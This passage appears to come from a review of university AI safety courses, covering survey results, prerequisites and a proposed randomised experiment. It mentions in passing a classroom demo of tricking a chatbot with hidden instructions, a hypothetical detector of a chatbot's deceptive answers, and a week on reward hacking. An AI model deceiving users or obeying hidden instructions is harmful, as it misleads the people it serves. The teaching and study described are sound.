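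The first two weeks, 29 per cent of the course, covered machine learning and generative models. That is about twice the share that BlueDot gave machine learning in its 2023 governance course. Alignment took up most of weeks 3 to 6, and teams presented their final projects in week 7. Students planned evaluations in class instead of programming. For the midterm, each team chose a failure, such as a model confidently stating falsehoods, and proposed tests for it and one or two remedies. In the final report, teams also had to say whom the failure could harm and which results would count as success.

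The university sent all 35 students an anonymous survey at the end, and 19 answered. Thirteen (68.4 per cent) gave the top rating, "sufficiently achieved", for the machine learning fundamentals. Three chose the next rating, one chose the middle, and two (10.5 per cent) said they had not achieved them at all. The answers about ethics and safety reasoning were similar: 11 students gave the top rating and two gave the lowest.

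Sixteen of the 35 students didn't answer. If none of them had learned the fundamentals even somewhat, the success rate for the class would be 46 per cent (16 out of 35). If all of them had, it would be 91 per cent (32 out of 35).

Tan and colleagues suggest that the low ratings came from weak preparation in machine learning, the compressed timetable and the lack of coding. They saw the classes, so their explanation is plausible. But the survey had only five rating questions and two open ones, none about previous study, so nobody can check whether the beginners gave the low ratings. The two low ratings on each question may also have come from the same two people, who could have struggled to follow the classes or misread the scale.

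The course had no coding and two weeks of background. After one round, ten students wrote comments. Some wanted more technical work "with actual coding", and others wanted fewer guest lectures. Tan and colleagues thought that short demonstrations would satisfy most requests for technical work. They are considering demonstrations of five to eight minutes, in which the instructor might trick a chatbot with hidden instructions, and a bridging module of a few introductory videos with a quiz.

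One of the seven teams later turned its project into a paper for a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. This shows that a course without labs can lead to research. But if the paper included experiments, the team must have learned to run them elsewhere.

### Courses in Japan and elsewhere

Tan and colleagues also compared nine courses and programmes by how much structured technical practice each included, such as attacking a model, checking it for bias or reproducing a paper. They used public syllabi and course pages.

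| Course or programme | Focus | Technical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Introduction to AI Safety | Technical safety | Yes |
| Princeton, AI Safety seminar (2024) | Technical alignment | Limited |
| UC Berkeley, student-led introduction | Introduction with small projects | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon, Trustworthy AI | Trustworthy machine learning | Yes |
| MIT, ethics courses for engineers | Ethics and governance | Limited |
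| BlueDot Impact | Alignment and governance | Partial |
| University of Tokyo, AI and Social Justice | Ethics and social justice | Limited |
| University of Tsukuba, human-centred AI | Human-centred AI | Limited or varies |
| Tokyo and Kyoto, workshops and seminars | Governance and philosophy | Limited |

One paper concludes that Japanese universities teach AI ethics but offer few courses that connect how models work with how to test them. It calls for such courses partly because students in Japan already use generative AI heavily and have moral concerns about it. In a 2021 survey reproduced in the paper, 58 per cent of students named unemployment as their moral concern about AI, and only 3 per cent named mistakes by AI systems.

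The table is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. Most of the foreign courses have safety or trustworthiness in their titles, while the Japanese ones are about ethics, human-centred design or governance. A selection of only ethics courses from the United States would probably also have shown little technical practice, as the MIT entry suggests. Tan and colleagues call their selection illustrative.

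Some ratings are also doubtful. The text describes Princeton students doing coding projects based on safety papers, but the table lists only readings and talks and rates the technical practice as limited. A rating of "yes" is supposed to mean that the practice is required, yet by 2025 a Stanford student could submit policy recommendations as a project. The Shibaura course would probably be rated "limited" or "partial" on the same scale, because its students planned tests but didn't run them.

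### Building classifiers without prerequisites

The other evidence comes from general AI courses, which include at most a week or two of alignment content. They are relevant because they test whether students without a technical background can do technical work.

UNIV 182 at George Mason University has the most ambitious practical work. Shehu reports that its first round, in autumn 2025, had 38 students. More than 80 per cent came from outside science and engineering, and most had never written code. They first trained image classifiers in a graphical tool that requires no programming. They then moved to prepared notebooks, where they changed settings, ran the code and recorded what happened. One assignment was to alter a network step by step and study maps of the parts of an image that influenced its answer.

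Practical work also led students to questions that a lecture might not have covered. When students had to build a classifier for smiling faces, they declined to upload their own photos because they were concerned about consent. They considered generating artificial faces, then asked whose photos the generator had been trained on.

The midterm was the assignment closest to AI safety research. Teams tested whether consumer chatbots could reason, and they marked each answer separately from its explanation because a correct answer may come with a faulty explanation. Thirty-six of the 38 students submitted it, the most for any individual or take-home work. In a later assignment, more than half of the submissions included systematic tests of an AI tool's output, although the instructions hadn't asked for them. That is better evidence than a satisfaction rating because it records what students did.

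Thirty-three students passed, and the other five had each submitted between one and five of the eight assignments. So the students who kept going could do the work, but it isn't clear whether those who stopped had found it too hard.

Shehu's larger claim is that students moved up Bloom's taxonomy. She coded their work at four stages and converted the codes to Bloom's levels. In the first assignment, 90 per cent of the reasoning was at the level of applying or below. By the final project, 95 per cent involved analysing, evaluating or creating.

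Part of this rise comes from the conversion rules. A general worry about society counted as remembering or understanding in the first assignment, but a similar worry counted as applying in the debates that followed, and even a superficial analysis counted as analysing in the final project. The rules also have no code for creating before the final project. A student whose reasoning stayed the same could therefore have appeared to improve. The last stage includes only six teams, so the two-thirds that Shehu reports as reasoning specifically about the ethical consequences of their designs were four teams. She designed, taught and graded the course herself, and she acknowledges that she can't separate its effect from the motivation of the students who chose it.

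### Hard readings at the University of Texas

The University of Texas at Austin has run its AI course in two forms, and the change between them is a useful example of how teachers can respond when beginners struggle. The one-credit version had 788 sign-ups in 2023: 132 undergraduates taking it for credit, 631 auditors from the university and 25 outsiders. According to *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*, 51 per cent of the 159 people who rated the readings found them difficult, compared with 30 per cent for the lectures. One student called some of the reading "mathematically challenging" and suggested adding prerequisite courses.

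The organisers made the readings easier instead. Staff from outside computer science reviewed them, and the course team replaced several journal articles with blog posts and news stories. The organisers then expanded the course to three credits for undergraduates only, still with no prerequisites. A second paper, also called *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*, reports that 206 students completed the 2024 version and only seven withdrew. Over a quarter of the students' comments called the readings helpful, though some students still objected to their level or length.

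This lowered the effective prerequisite, but students who read a news story about an experiment don't practise reading the paper that reports it. The surveys didn't test whether students could follow a research paper by the end of the course, which is the skill a future alignment researcher would need most.

The 2024 course also had practical assignments, although its teachers describe them as non-programming. Students trained an image classifier on webcam photos of nearby objects, saw it do worse on photos from the internet, and improved it by adding more varied examples. They also learned that accuracy can mislead. If 95 of 100 test photos show cups, a classifier that always answers "cup" is 95 per cent accurate but cannot tell cups from other objects. A law student could do this work and learn why a company's single accuracy figure proves little.

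At the end of the 2023 version, the organisers asked participants to rate their abilities as they were before the course and as they were now. The 151 who answered rated their technical literacy an average of 1.36 points higher on a five-point scale, and the smallest gain on any of the ten statements was 0.97. Both questions came at the end because beginners may rate themselves too highly before they know how much there is to learn, which would hide real progress. But people who have spent a term on a course may also remember knowing less than they did.

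The respondents weren't typical of those who signed up, either. The survey counted towards the undergraduates' grades, so most of them answered, but only about 44 of the 656 auditors (7 per cent) did. Live attendance fell from 387 in the first week to 170 later, and people who gave up because the material was too hard were probably among the least likely to answer.

### Teaching machine learning outside computing

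*Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of learner. Majors usually learn the mathematics behind an algorithm. Non-majors, such as life scientists, usually learn to build applications while treating the algorithm as a black box. Users need to know what an algorithm does, where it fails and how to interpret its output. A law student who will question expert witnesses is a user, but most machine learning prerequisites suit majors.

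Sulmont and colleagues interviewed instructors who taught a wide range of non-majors, including law students, psychologists and business people. The instructors often mentioned that students attributed human qualities, such as common sense, to computers. One instructor who taught both majors and non-majors had noticed this only among the non-majors. AI safety teachers should expect the same problem with words like "wants" and "deceives".

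The instructors also described ways to work around difficulties with mathematics. One had students act as a neural network by passing notes along and altering each note according to a rule. Others had students work through small problems by hand. Some instructors avoided teaching with mathematics, and only one described helping students with it, by telling journalism students that they weren't good at mathematics "yet".

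A biologist among the instructors thought non-majors learn better from someone in their own field than in a computer science department. If so, requiring law students to take a standard machine learning course before AI safety may be a poor way to prepare them. On a related question, *Integrating machine learning concepts into undergraduate classes* (2022) found that undergraduates who generally lacked the mathematical prerequisites learned more when machine learning was taught alongside a course's normal content than in separate workshops. An AI safety teacher could apply this by explaining gradient descent in the week on reward hacking instead of in a separate unit beforehand, though the study wasn't about AI safety and didn't compare either method with a full prerequisite course.

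Sulmont and colleagues end by asking how much mathematics a course for non-majors needs and whether it needs any programming. These questions are still central to the dispute.

### Whether prerequisites predict grades

None of these studies compares students' later grades with the courses they had taken before. Some instructors in Sulmont's study blamed students' difficulties on missing or forgotten mathematics, but they had no figures to support this.

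Simply comparing grades wouldn't be enough to show that a prerequisite helps. Suppose an open AI safety course has 40 students who have taken linear algebra and average 82, and 40 who haven't and average 74. Linear algebra might explain the eight-point gap, but students who choose it may already be better at mathematics or more interested in technical subjects, and might have averaged 82 without it. Comparing students with similar earlier grades would remove some of this bias, but not the part that comes from differences in interest.

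Courses that enforce their prerequisites, such as Barak's, have the opposite problem, because nobody without the preparation gets a grade.

A university that uses a placement exam would provide a better natural test. If students who score below 60 have to take a bridging course, students who scored 59 and 61 are nearly identical except for that course. If the students just below the line later do better in AI safety than those just above it, the bridging course probably helped. However, the department would need many students near the line and would learn little about the course's effect on those far below it.

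### What self-ratings leave open

Students' self-ratings improve in very different courses. In *We Are AI* (2025), a public course for non-technical audiences that used case studies and discussion and avoided technical depth, participants' average rating of their own understanding rose from roughly 4 to 6 out of 10. Twelve of 15 participants in one round and 18 of 26 in the next completed both surveys. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) reports gains among 26 students at Lehigh University who learned to use AI tools for reviewing literature. If courses with discussion, non-programming assignments and practical tool use all report gains, the gains can't show which technical depth is best.

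Self-ratings also tend to follow whatever a course emphasised. Gogovi's students became much more confident about spotting AI errors, from 2.9 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in reading complex papers rose only from 3.7 to 4.1, which could easily have been chance. Gogovi attributes the smaller rise to their high initial confidence, which left less room to improve. That may be so, but a high starting score is weak evidence of skill, because people often overrate their understanding until they have to explain something.

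Gogovi also noticed a difference in the methods sections of students' literature reviews, which they had to write without AI-generated text. Students who had made their own decisions described them accurately, while those who had let the AI manage the process wrote vague or inaccurate accounts. Teachers of AI safety could learn more from a task like this than from another rating scale.

Studies that measure students' work instead of their confidence can still mislead if they use different measures before and after the course. *The World of AI* (2025) compares first-year engineering students' answers to a survey before a course with their scores for final presentations. All five learning outcomes improved significantly. But students answer a survey without preparation and rehearse a presentation, so some would have scored higher on the presentation even if they had learned nothing.

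Without a comparison group, even perfect tests before and after a course can't show what students would have learned anyway. The Shibaura students, for example, were already heavy users of AI tools and could have picked up a good deal from the news or other classes over the seven weeks. Also, none of these evaluations followed students into later courses or jobs. Shehu says it is still unknown whether her students' skills will last, and ARENA's lasting effect on its graduates' careers is also unknown.

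### An experiment that could settle more of the dispute

A university could test the value of technical depth by randomly assigning students to a conceptual or a practical version of the same AI safety course, with the same teachers, hours and topics. In the week on interpretability, for example, the conceptual class would discuss what a probe can show, while the practical class would train one and try to break it. Random assignment matters because students who chose the practical version themselves would probably be better prepared and keener on programming.

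At the end, every student would critique a safety paper they hadn't seen, and the teachers could plant mistakes in it. Suppose the paper describes a detector that catches 90 per cent of a chatbot's deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of its honest ones, and concludes that nine out of ten flagged answers are deceptive. If one answer in 100 is deceptive, the detector flags 90 deceptive answers and 495 honest ones out of every 10,000, so only 15 per cent of the flagged answers are deceptive. The paper might also recommend that courts accept the detector's results as proof, although the researchers tested it on only one chatbot. A law student might catch this second mistake but miss the first.

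Two markers would grade each critique without knowing which class the student had been in. Otherwise, a teacher who believed in practical work might unconsciously reward it. The test should include mistakes of both kinds and shouldn't ask students to write code, because coding would favour the practical class.

The number of students needed depends on how large a difference the university wants to detect. If marks have a standard deviation of 12 points, half a standard deviation is six points, enough to move an average student above about 69 per cent of the other class. The usual formula for the number of students in each class is 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d², where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 62.7, and a small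 correction for estimating the standard deviation raises this to 64 in each class.

| What the university wants to detect | Students per class |
|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation in the critique marks | 64 |
| The same, if students also write a critique at the start and the two marks correlate at 0.6 | About 41 |
| The same without a first critique, if students learn in groups of eight and 5 per cent of the variation in marks is between groups | About 87 |
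| Three-tenths of a standard deviation | About 175 |
| A rise from 30 to 45 per cent in the share who later take a machine learning course | About 160 |

Shibaura, with 35 students a year, would need about four years to reach 128. The Texas course had enough students in one term. Smaller universities could run the same experiment together if each one assigned its own students at random, so that differences between universities didn't affect the result.

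This would show whether practical teaching helps on average, but teachers mostly disagree about whether it helps beginners. To test this, the university would have to assign prepared and unprepared students to the two versions separately and compare how much each group benefits. Practical work might raise machine learning students' marks by six points but do nothing for law students if they spend the term stuck on error messages. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups' benefits would take four times as many students, about 512 in all, if half of them are beginners.

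The university should also check its records two years later, with the students' consent, to see who went on to machine learning, technology law or another safety course. This would test the claims that open courses lead people into technical work and that practical work discourages some students. But with 64 students per class, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 54 per cent in the share who take machine learning.
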